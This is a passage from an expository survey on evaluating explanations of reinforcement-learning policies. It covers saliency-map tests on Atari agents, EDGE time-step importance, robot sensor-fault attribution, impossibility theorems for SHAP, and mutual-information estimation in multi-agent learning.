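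They conclude that attention to the yellow line is redundant. As further evidence, they trained a policy on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-preserving mask still highlighted the line. This doesn't prove that the line had no effect on that policy, because a network can respond to something it never encountered in training.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the yellow line does affect the original policy's actions. Adding more yellow lines made the actions under the action-preserving mask agree more closely with the original ones, and removing the line made them agree less. They suggest that the line helps the agent locate itself precisely. If so, the mask that highlighted it faithfully explained the steering, even though the line made little difference to the return. The two masks differ in the same way as Beechey and colleagues' scores for behaviour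 and for returns. Yang and colleagues accept that action-preserving masks help people predict what an agent will do, and hope that the two kinds of mask can complement each other.

The basic method compares only the reward from the next step. This could be a serious problem for a braking policy, because a car that fails to brake may not hit anything for several seconds. A mask that hides a distant obstacle could leave the next reward unchanged and still lead to a crash. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that compares rewards over several steps, and with ten steps its masks highlighted lines further up the road.

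### Which moments decided the result?

A long episode may depend on a few decisions, and scores for features don't identify them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, give an importance score to each time step, using only recorded states, actions and rewards. They train a model to predict an episode's final reward:

1. A recurrent network reads the episode and turns each time step into a list of numbers. A small network also produces a summary of the whole episode.
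2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs, produces one number $f_t$ for each step. It takes account of similarities between steps and between episodes.
3. A linear regression predicts the final reward as $\sum_t w_t f_t$, and the weight $w_t$ gives the importance of step $t$. For wins and losses, a classifier with one set of weights per result takes its place.

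In the main version the weights are the same for every episode, so a high $w_{40}$ marks the fortieth step as important in all of them. This makes more sense for games that always start in much the same way than it would for driving, where the fortieth second of one trip has little in common with that of another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most strongly with the important ones. They also describe a version whose weights vary between episodes.

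EDGE tests its scores by taking the longest unbroken run among the highest-scoring steps and replaying the episode up to that point. It then replaces the agent's actions with random ones during the run and lets the policy finish the game. If a short run of random actions greatly changes the final reward, the scores correctly identified steps that mattered. EDGE did better on this test than the alternatives in Pong and in two simulated contests between robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

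They also used the scores to attack and improve agents. In the attack, they forced the agent to act randomly at 30 steps that were important across many winning games. To patch a policy, they replayed lost games with random actions at critical steps and stored the actions that turned losses into wins. The table shows the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Use | Game | EDGE | Best alternative |
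|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 |
| Attack | You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 |
| Attack | Kick-And-Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 |
| Patch | Pong | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| Patch | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Patch | Kick-And-Defend | +1.2 | +1.2 |

EDGE was clearly better than the other methods at guiding attacks in Pong, but in the other two games its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison also has no control with 30 randomly chosen steps, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the choice of steps. The patches helped only a little.

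A more useful result came from You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a runner has to get past a blocker. An adversarial blocker had learned to win by falling in a way that made the runner fall too. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave the most weight to the steps in which the blocker did this. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 25.4 for the best alternative.

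EDGE learns from recorded episodes, so it can give high scores to steps that reveal the result but didn't decide it. In a lost game of Pong, it highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. These steps predict the loss very well, but Guo and colleagues explain that the agent lost because it was out of position, and it may have made that mistake much earlier. To find the mistake, someone would have to replay the game from earlier points with different actions and see when the agent could still have reached the ball.

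## Do importance scores survive tests against known facts?

A saliency map can be accurate while the explanation people draw from it is wrong. To test an explanation, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer or can find it by experiment. They have moved objects in Atari games, scrambled a network's weights, broken a robot's sensors and checked what policies do in altered states. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what the score is supposed to show.

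### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) began this line of testing for reinforcement learning in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first examined how other researchers used saliency maps. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. In all 46 claims, the researchers interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

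Some of the claims may be impossible to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. The count is a little unfair, though, because it includes six claims by Mott and colleagues and lists no experiment for any of them, although their paper describes the fish they injected into Seaquest.

Atrey and colleagues propose writing such claims in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it, which results in a certain behaviour. They test the claim with ToyBox, a simulator that lets them move a brick or an enemy in the game itself and then draws the frame as usual. If the agent has learned to recognise the object, the object should stay salient wherever they move it.

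Atrey and colleagues' best-known test uses Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top layers. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, so people conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the paddle and ball to the far left, but this did not restore the original saliency pattern. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, which a general rule about tunnels would not explain.

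This result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the map. If a network responds to missing bricks in only one part of the screen, accurate maps would show a bright tunnel there and a dim one elsewhere. The researchers compared only the maps in this test, and do not report whether the agent stopped hitting the ball towards the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues next studied Amidar, in which the player must walk along every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised a route and used the score to tell where it was on that route. They altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, or making it count down from 3,000.

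All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The displayed score therefore influenced the agent's behaviour, as the maps suggested. But the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course over time in every version, so the maps did not indicate which change would do the most harm. For maps made by masking objects, the correlation between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

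The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives very small p-values for three of the four. Those p-values are weak evidence for the maps, because with a thousand time steps even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from the researchers setting the saliency to zero for the rest of the episode after a death.

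Enemies in Amidar's saliency maps seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching nearby enemies to avoid them. For object masking, the recorded frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.063 and 0.039 for all five enemies.

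In maps made by blurring, all five enemies were brighter in the recordings when they were nearer to the player, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still had a statistically significant correlation, and it was just −0.126. Distance therefore probably wasn't why nearer enemies were brighter in the recordings. The cause may have been something that usually varies with distance, such as the part of the board where the player and enemy meet.

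These experiments cover two deterministic games and convolutional agents without memory, all trained with the A2C algorithm. They can't show how many of the 46 published claims are false, but three natural interpretations of saliency maps failed when tested. Atrey and colleagues conclude that such maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

### Scrambling the network's weights

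*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) uses automatic tests, which don't require people to think of claims to check. It compares five methods on DQN agents for four Atari games, all of which only need to query the agent: LIME, RISE, SARFA, the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a single-colour patch over the frame and measures how the chosen action's value changes.

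Their first test, called a sanity check, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. The researchers redraw the map after each step. If the map still looks like the original, it can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

Most of the maps changed considerably, but the blurring method's maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. This is a serious failing, because the output layer turns the network's internal features into a value for each action, and randomising it makes the choice of action arbitrary. The method failed because its formula adds up the changes in the outputs for all actions. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, changes the network's internal features, which is likely to change some of the outputs even if the output layer's weights are random. When Huber and colleagues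 measured only the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference.

LIME also appeared to fail, but only on one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares the edges in two maps. LIME gives each patch of the image a single score, and the patch boundaries stay the same when the weights change. The edges therefore match even if the scores do not, so the measure was probably at fault.

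A method can pass this sanity check and still be wrong. For example, if a method computed the correct scores for an obstacle and a traffic light but swapped them, its maps would change with the weights as much as correct maps would. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to identify methods that don't work at all.

### Uncovering the most important pixels first

To measure whether the highlighted pixels actually influence the agent, Huber and colleagues used an insertion metric:

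1. They cover the whole frame.
2. They uncover 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those that the map ranks highest.
3. They feed the partly covered frame to the agent and record its output for the action it chose in the original frame.
4. They repeat this until the whole frame is visible, and then compute the area under the resulting curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the output rises early and the area is large. One output was the action's estimated value, $Q(s,a)$, which largely reflects how good the whole situation is. The other was the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much the action's value exceeds the agent's estimate for the state as a whole. The researchers tried both black and random noise to cover the pixels.

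The table shows which method had the highest average over 1,000 states in each game. "Random" means that a map with randomly ranked pixels had the highest average.

| Game | Value, black cover | Value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | RISE |
| Frostbite | Occlusion | RISE | SARFA | Random |
| Space Invaders | LIME | RISE | SARFA | Random |
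| Breakout | LIME | LIME | LIME | RISE |

No method was best throughout. The random maps did best in two cases, but their margins were tiny compared with the variation between states. This suggests that no method clearly did better than chance in those cases.

Some of the differences reflect what each method measures. SARFA is designed to isolate the chosen action and did best on advantage in three games when the cover was black. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the on-screen score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to go left or right. SARFA's maps could therefore be right about the action, and the other maps right about the value estimate.

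A more serious problem is that the test partly measures whether it hides pixels in a similar way to the method it is testing. Occlusion and SARFA did well under a black cover when they had also used black to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched both methods away from black, their results under the black cover fell to about the level of random maps. But Occlusion's value result for Ms Pac-Man under the noise cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98 when its maps were made with a grey patch. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on the insertion metric itself, which makes the metric a less independent test of the methods.

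The toy braking policies show what insertion can and can't detect. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and a red light, and covering a signal sets it to 0. Policy B brakes only for obstacles, so the car brakes after one step if the map ranks the obstacle first, and after two if it ranks the light first. Insertion correctly scores the obstacle-first map higher.

Policy A brakes for either the light or the obstacle. Suppose the scene also contains a billboard, which has no effect, and a map ranks the light first, the billboard second and the obstacle last. Uncovering the light is enough to make the car brake, so uncovering the other two cannot raise the curve any further. The map gets a perfect result even though it ranks the obstacle below the billboard.

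### A robot with a known sensor fault

In Atari games, nobody knows the correct importance scores in advance. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) created cases with a known answer by corrupting the sensors of Go2, a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a trained walking policy. They injected 37 faults, such as constant offsets and stuck readings, and used several methods to try to identify which of 34 sensor units was responsible.

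Their own method uses a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the policy's actions without access to its internals. Apart from a limit on the size of the corrections, it predicts the action $u_t$ as

$$u_t \approx u_F(\varphi_t) + b(\varphi_t) + \sum_i c_{i,t}$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the robot's position in its stride, $u_F$ is its regular gait, $b$ is the usual correction at that point in the stride, and $c_{i,t}$ is the contribution of sensor input $i$. The method finds corrections more than two standard deviations from the usual one and attributes them to the sensor that pushed them furthest in the abnormal direction.

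The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The first multiplies the square of how unusual each reading is by the square of the policy's gradient, which requires access to the policy's internals. The second uses only how unusual the reading is. The third fits a set of decision trees to the policy's actions and explains them with TreeSHAP, a fast way of computing Shapley values for trees.

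Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis was useful by running new episodes in which they corrected the suspected sensor's readings or replaced them with normal values for that point in the stride. They did this for 20 of the faults.

| Basis for choosing the sensor | Faults identified (of 37) | Successful walks (of 640) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Surrogate | 27 | 429 |
| Policy gradients | 33 | 408 |
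| TreeSHAP | 5 | 277 |
| Unusual readings | 8 | 248 |
| Known faulty sensor | 37 | 451 |

In one case, a sensor in the robot's rear left thigh had a constant offset of 0.3. The surrogate attributed 49% of the abnormal correction to that sensor. The robot walked successfully in 3 of 16 episodes with the fault, and in all 16 after the repair.

Looking for unusual readings worked badly, presumably because one faulty sensor makes the whole robot move strangely and the healthy sensors record that movement. The gradient method identified slightly more faults than the surrogate, though the difference could be due to chance. Gradients gave policy A's two signals no importance, but they seem better suited to a walking policy that continually makes small adjustments.

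TreeSHAP did poorly even though the trees predicted the policy's normal actions about as well as the surrogate did, with each explaining nearly 98% of the variation. A model can therefore imitate a policy closely in normal conditions and still be useless for explaining a failure. The result doesn't show that Shapley values fail in general, because TreeSHAP explained the trees rather than the policy, and the trees may have responded differently from the policy to readings outside their training data. Ziegler and colleagues also caution that other differences between the procedures limit what the comparison shows.

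The ranking did not hold for two other robots, Go1 and ANYmal C. Repairs guided by gradients led to 602 successful walks out of 704, compared with 570 for the surrogate. TreeSHAP, with trees built in a different way, reached 505, well above the 359 without any repair. All these results come from simulations of one policy. The researchers had also chosen ten of the 37 faults for Go2 partly on the basis of the surrogate's early results. The surrogate identified 19 of the other 27.

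### Predicting decisions in altered states

A good explanation of a policy should help someone predict what the policy will do next. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a benchmark using Crafter, an open-world game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three policies with different rewards. One reward favours finding diamonds, another favours collecting many items, and the third penalises attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain all three policies, because their rewards differ.

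The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question. A language model writes an explanation, usually with the help of SHAP and other tools. A second language model, the evaluator, derives five predictions from the explanation. Each prediction specifies a change to the state and the action the policy should then take. The researchers make each change, run the policy and count how many predictions match the policy's actions.

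| Explanation | All questions | "Why" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Language model with tools, following fixed steps | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| The same, after the model reconsidered its draft | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| The same, after testing the claims on the policy | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The last row shows the method that Kim and colleagues propose. If the language model's draft includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, the system can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Claims that fail such a test don't go into the final explanation. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without testing the claims didn't help, so the improvement came from the tests.

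The column for "why" questions is the most relevant to importance scores. With the tools but without testing, the language model did no better than without tools. The raw output of the tools did better than both, so the model may have lost some useful information when it put the output into words. But this column covers only ten scenarios, and the raw output came from several tools, so the result doesn't measure SHAP alone.

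The benchmark also favours the proposed method, because both the method and the evaluation edit states and run the policy. The tests differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a system that makes the same number of extra queries without aiming them at specific claims. The result of 0.46 is useful for comparing methods under this procedure, but it isn't the proportion of statements that are true.

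A further experiment shows why the choice of policy matters. Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to classifiers that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where random guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, more than any system that used tools. It could guess that a higher glucose level makes a diabetes diagnosis more likely without any information about the particular classifier. Similarly, someone who had never examined policy A could correctly predict that it stops at red lights. The test is informative with policy B because the obvious guess is wrong.

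### When the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that when tests favour different explanations, asking which test is correct is often the wrong question. They consider three common tests for prediction models. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its output, and let $R$ be the set of features that the explanation identifies as important.

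- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the features in $R$ remain, $s(x) - s(x^{R})$. A smaller drop is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when only the features in $R$ are removed, $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$. A larger drop is better.
- Infidelity measures how badly the importance scores $\phi$ predict the effect of random changes $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

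Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, in a variation on policy A, a car brakes with a pressure of 0.8 if there is an obstacle or a red light, and adds 0.2 if the road is wet. Suppose all three conditions hold, so the pressure is 1. One explanation names the red light and another names the wet road.

| Explanation | Pressure with this feature alone | Pressure without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
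|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wet road | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks the red light above the wet road, because the light alone would have caused most of the braking. Comprehensiveness reverses the order, because removing the light changes nothing while the obstacle is there. An engineer should use sufficiency to find out whether the car would stop for a red light on an empty, dry road, and comprehensiveness to find out what would happen in this situation if the light sensor failed.

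Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incompletely defined until someone specifies what the explanation claims. It might claim that the output depends on certain features, that those features are enough to produce the output, or that the scores predict how the output will change. This is convincing for the braking example but less so for the Atari benchmark, where the ranking changed with the covering. Hardly anyone needs to know how an agent would act if most of its screen were black rather than noisy, so that disagreement looks more like a measurement problem. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be part of the explanation's claim or a measurement problem, depending on the setting.

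Explanation methods often disagree with one another, so the choice of test may determine which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A known fact about the data can also be the wrong standard for judging an explanation of a model. Suppose a car's camera picks up glare as well as obstacles, and the network subtracts the reading of a separate glare sensor to see the obstacles more clearly. The glare reading alone gives no information about whether there is an obstacle. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a feature a suppressor variable and criticises many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and gradients, for giving it importance. But the network uses the glare reading, so a high score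 is faithful to the network and would be wrong only if it were read as a claim that glare is a sign of obstacles.

### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Some questions are beyond a whole family of importance scores, however carefully people compute them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for scores that are complete and linear. Complete scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs:

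$$\sum_i \phi_i(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If two models are added together, linear scores for the combined model equal the sum of the scores for each. SHAP has both properties because they are among Shapley's four conditions. Integrated Gradients also has both. It adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input.

The difficulty arises even with a single input. Suppose two policies each set the brake pressure according to the gap to the car in front. The gap is now 20 metres, and the reference inputs are the four gaps in the table, all equally common.

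| Gap in metres | Cautious policy | Reckless policy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Since there is only one input, a complete method has to give it a score of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for both policies. If the gap shrinks to 18 metres, the cautious policy will brake harder and the reckless policy will ease off, so an engineer can't use the score to predict what the car will do.

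Reading the score in a cleverer way won't help. Suppose a rule answers "harder" with probability $p$ when the score is 0.1. It is right about the cautious policy with probability $p$ and about the reckless one with probability $1 - p$, and these always add up to 1, just as they would for a guess that ignored the score. The theorem extends this to many inputs. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of correctly detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. For any rule based on complete and linear scores,

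$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The argument assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave either way near the input and compensate elsewhere, and that some of the reference inputs lie elsewhere, so that the compensation affects the average. In the example, the pressure at 40 metres makes the two averages match. If the pressure had to be a straight-line function of the gap, the engineer could work out the slope from the score and would have an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues observe that neural networks are easily flexible enough.

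The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that SHAP is uninformative about every network. Bilodeau and colleagues report, however, that the problem also affects networks trained on real data. Nor does the theorem prove that no method can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and the trouble follows from that. (An unreviewed preprint, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, does claim a conflict between conditions for features that vary together.)

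A plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It would distinguish the two policies, because around 20 metres the pressure falls with distance in one and rises in the other. But it would miss a sudden drop in pressure at 19 metres.

The engineer can settle the question with one more query, by setting the gap to 18 metres and reading off the pressure. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. They prove that such brute-force querying can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Checking one specific change takes one query if the policy is deterministic, but checking the whole range of gaps from 10 to 20 metres takes many, and the policy could still respond unexpectedly at a gap between two tested values.

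SHAP also queries the policy. To calculate the average in the example, it has to run the policy at 18 metres, which gives the engineer's answer. It then averages that result with the others, so the final score no longer shows the answer.

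## What do entropy and mutual information say about a policy?

Importance scores usually explain one decision at a time, whereas entropy and mutual information describe how a policy behaves on average across all the situations it encounters. Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's actions are. Mutual information measures how much more predictable they become once you know something else, such as whether a traffic light is red.

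Entropy and mutual information are both measured in bits. Researchers can compute them from logs of behaviour or from a network's activations, and can also retrain a policy with a limit on how many bits it may take from its observations.

### Counting the bits in policy A

Let $Y$ be the policy's action and $p(y)$ the share of situations in which it chooses action $y$. The entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

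A policy that brakes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss, and a policy that always brakes has an entropy of 0. Policy A brakes for an obstacle or a red light, so it brakes in three of its four equally common situations. Its entropy is $-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25$, or about 0.811 bits.

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

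$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is 0 only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Suppose someone knows whether there is an obstacle ahead of a car driven by policy A. If there is one, the car will certainly brake. If there isn't, braking depends on the light, which is as uncertain as a coin toss. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the obstacle signal gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the action. By symmetry, the light gives the same amount.

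The two amounts add up to only 0.623 bits, because each signal is more informative to someone who already knows the other. Conditional mutual information measures this extra knowledge:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X,Z)$$

Someone who knows about the obstacle still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the light removes all of it. The light therefore adds 0.5 bits to the 0.311 bits from the obstacle signal, for a total of 0.811 bits.

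Mutual information gives both signals credit, unlike removing one signal at a time, because it also counts the situations in which only one is present. For the same reason, it can't explain one particular stop. Like a Shapley value, it depends on how often each signal appears on the road. If each were present only a tenth of the time, each alone would give 0.28 bits.

### Why policy B's logs are not enough

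Policy B brakes only for obstacles, but in its logs obstacles and red lights always appear together. Suppose both are present in half the records. The action then has 1 bit of entropy, and each signal has 1 bit of mutual information with the action. Given either signal, the other adds no information about the action.

Someone who computed only mutual information might conclude that both signals are essential, and someone who computed only conditional mutual information might conclude that neither matters. Both values are correct for the log, but no calculation on the log can show which signal the policy uses.

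Queries can. Somebody presents all four combinations of the signals equally often, records the actions and applies the same formulas.

| Bits between | Policy B's logs | Queries with the signals separated |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle and action | 1 | 1 |
| Light and action | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle and action, given the light | 0 | 1 |
| Light and action, given the obstacle | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column has a causal interpretation because the person set the signals independently of each other and of everything else. The formula alone doesn't show causation. In logs, 1 bit could arise because the light caused the braking, because something else caused both, or because the two happened to coincide on that route.

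Even with queries, mutual information doesn't show the direction of an effect. If the light is red half the time and green the other half, a policy that brakes only for red and one that brakes only for green both have 1 bit of mutual information between light and action. An engineer has to look at the action probabilities for each color to tell the policies apart.

The total for a whole observation also doesn't show which feature matters. Measuring one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a car brakes whenever a slow truck is in its lane, and each vehicle is in the left or right lane at random. Knowing only one vehicle's lane gives 0 bits of information about braking, but knowing both gives 1 bit.

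### Estimating bits from a sample

The probabilities of the toy policies are known exactly. For a real policy, researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of samples, and the method they choose affects the result.

Binning is the simplest method. The researcher sorts the values into bins, counts how often each combination occurs and puts the frequencies into the formula. Distances need binning, but actions such as braking or continuing to drive are already separate categories. Wide bins hide differences between the values they group together, while narrow bins may contain too few samples.

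The resulting estimate tends to be too high, because random unevenness in the counts looks like dependence. If two variables are independent and have $m_X$ and $m_Y$ bins, the average error with $N$ samples is roughly

$$\frac{(m_X-1)(m_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With ten bins for distance and five possible actions, the estimated mutual information between distance and action would be about 0.26 bits from 100 samples, and 0.026 bits from 1,000, even if the policy ignored distance. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the Miller–Madow correction to subtract this kind of error. The correction sometimes subtracts slightly too much and gives a negative estimate, although true mutual information is never negative. They recommend treating values of around 0.0001 bits as 0.

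Nearest-neighbour methods estimate mutual information without bins. For each sample, they measure the distance to a near neighbour, such as the fourth-nearest, using both variables together, then count how many samples lie within that distance on each variable alone. If the variables are unrelated, many samples are close on one variable but not on the other, so the counts are high and the estimate is low. These methods work for continuous quantities such as speed and steering angle, but they need many samples when there are many variables, because even the nearest neighbours are then far apart.

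A variational bound replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with a guess. If $m(y)$ is any guess at how often the policy takes each action, then

$$I(X;Y) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x)}{m(y)}\right]$$

For policy A, guessing that it brakes half the time gives a bound of 1 bit. The correct guess, 75%, gives the exact value, 0.811 bits. Researchers can train a network to improve the guess, which makes such bounds useful as training objectives. But the bound may be loose, and calculating it requires the policy's action probabilities, which someone with only logs doesn't have. Other variational methods train a network to estimate mutual information from samples. Papadopoulos and Psannis warn against reporting estimates from one such method, MINE, as measurements.

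### One hundred runs of the same algorithm

Even a precise estimate may give little information about the algorithm that produced the policy. Papadopoulos and Psannis studied a game in which five agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each observes only how many cooperated in the previous round. Two were Q-learners, which keep a table of estimated action values and update it as they play. The other three followed fixed rules: always cooperate, never cooperate, or copy the majority.

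In 100 runs of the game that differed only in random seed, the Q-learners averaged about 0.62 bits of mutual information between observation and action over the last 4,000 of 12,000 rounds, but single runs ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits. The value was above 0.6 in 66 runs and below 0.3 in 16. A researcher who trained the agents only once could conclude either that Q-learning produces agents that respond to the group or that it produces agents that ignore it, depending on the seed.

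Mutual information varied even more for the agent that copied the majority, from 0.004 to 1 bit, although the agent's rule never changed. If the others nearly always cooperate, this agent does too, so its actions have almost no entropy, and mutual information can't exceed that entropy. In a separate set of runs, agents evolved by a genetic algorithm cooperated in only 0.3% of rounds, which limited their mutual information to about 0.03 bits. A low value can therefore mean that a policy ignores its observations or that it nearly always does the same thing, so anyone who reports mutual information should also report the entropy.

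### Permutation tests on agents that are still learning

Because estimates are rarely exactly 0, researchers often check them with a permutation test. They shuffle one variable many times, recompute the measure each time and call the original result significant if it is higher than nearly all the recomputed values. Shuffling breaks any link between the variables, so the recomputed values should show what chance alone produces.

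Papadopoulos and Psannis tested this procedure on pairs of agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. They mainly used transfer entropy, $I(Y_{t+1}; Z_t \mid Y_t)$, which measures how much one agent's action $Z_t$ reveals about another agent's next action $Y_{t+1}$ when that agent's last action $Y_t$ is already known. A sound test would flag about 5% of the pairs by chance. On complete training runs, the test flagged all 2,000 pairs in the cooperation game and 1,999 of 2,000 in a coordination game. In a smaller test with plain mutual information, it flagged all 400 pairs.

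This happens because the agents' behaviour changed during training. At first they chose actions at random, and they did so less often as training went on. Suppose two cars in different cities each brake in half the time steps in the first half of training and never in the second. Over the whole recording, each brakes in a quarter of the steps. If their braking were independent, they would brake together in a sixteenth of the steps, but they do so in an eighth. The mutual information is 0.07 bits, because when one car brakes, training must be in its first half, when the other car also brakes more.

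Shuffling one recording spreads its braking evenly over time, which removes the dependence from the shuffled data. The original looks significant by comparison, even though its statistical dependence isn't influence.

Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies. The table shows the share of unrelated pairs that each one flagged.

| Remedy | Cooperation game, one learner | Cooperation game, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
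|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the last third of training | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffle within blocks and condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Shuffling within blocks works because behaviour hardly changes within one block. With the two cars, shuffling separately in each half of training would leave the 0.07 bits in the shuffled data too, so the original data would no longer stand out. The researchers recommend this method, but it flagged 32% of unrelated pairs when they generated artificial data in which behaviour changed quickly within each block. It can also hide a real influence that acts slowly. In one test of such an influence, it detected 43% of the links, compared with 57% when the researchers used only the last third.

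Keeping the rate of random actions constant didn't solve the problem either. The test on complete runs still flagged 23.5% of unrelated pairs, probably because learning itself changed the agents' behaviour.

### Do agents use memory and private information?

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, used information measures to audit 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for teams of agents. Each agent usually observes only part of the situation, so success is supposed to require memory and coordination. To measure whether an agent uses its memory $M_t$, they computed

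$$I(M_t; Y_t \mid X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current observation. The value is positive if the past helps to predict the action beyond what the observation already reveals. They divided it by $H(Y_t \mid X_t)$ to get a share between 0 and 1. To find out whether memory was useful, they also trained policies with and without it, ten times each, and compared the returns.

Agents used history in all 37 scenarios according to the information measure, but memory significantly increased the return in only 16. Agents therefore often carry information about the past that doesn't increase their return. The return alone can also mislead. Memory brought no significant gain in the card game Hanabi, but Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithms failing to use memory well, not to the game.

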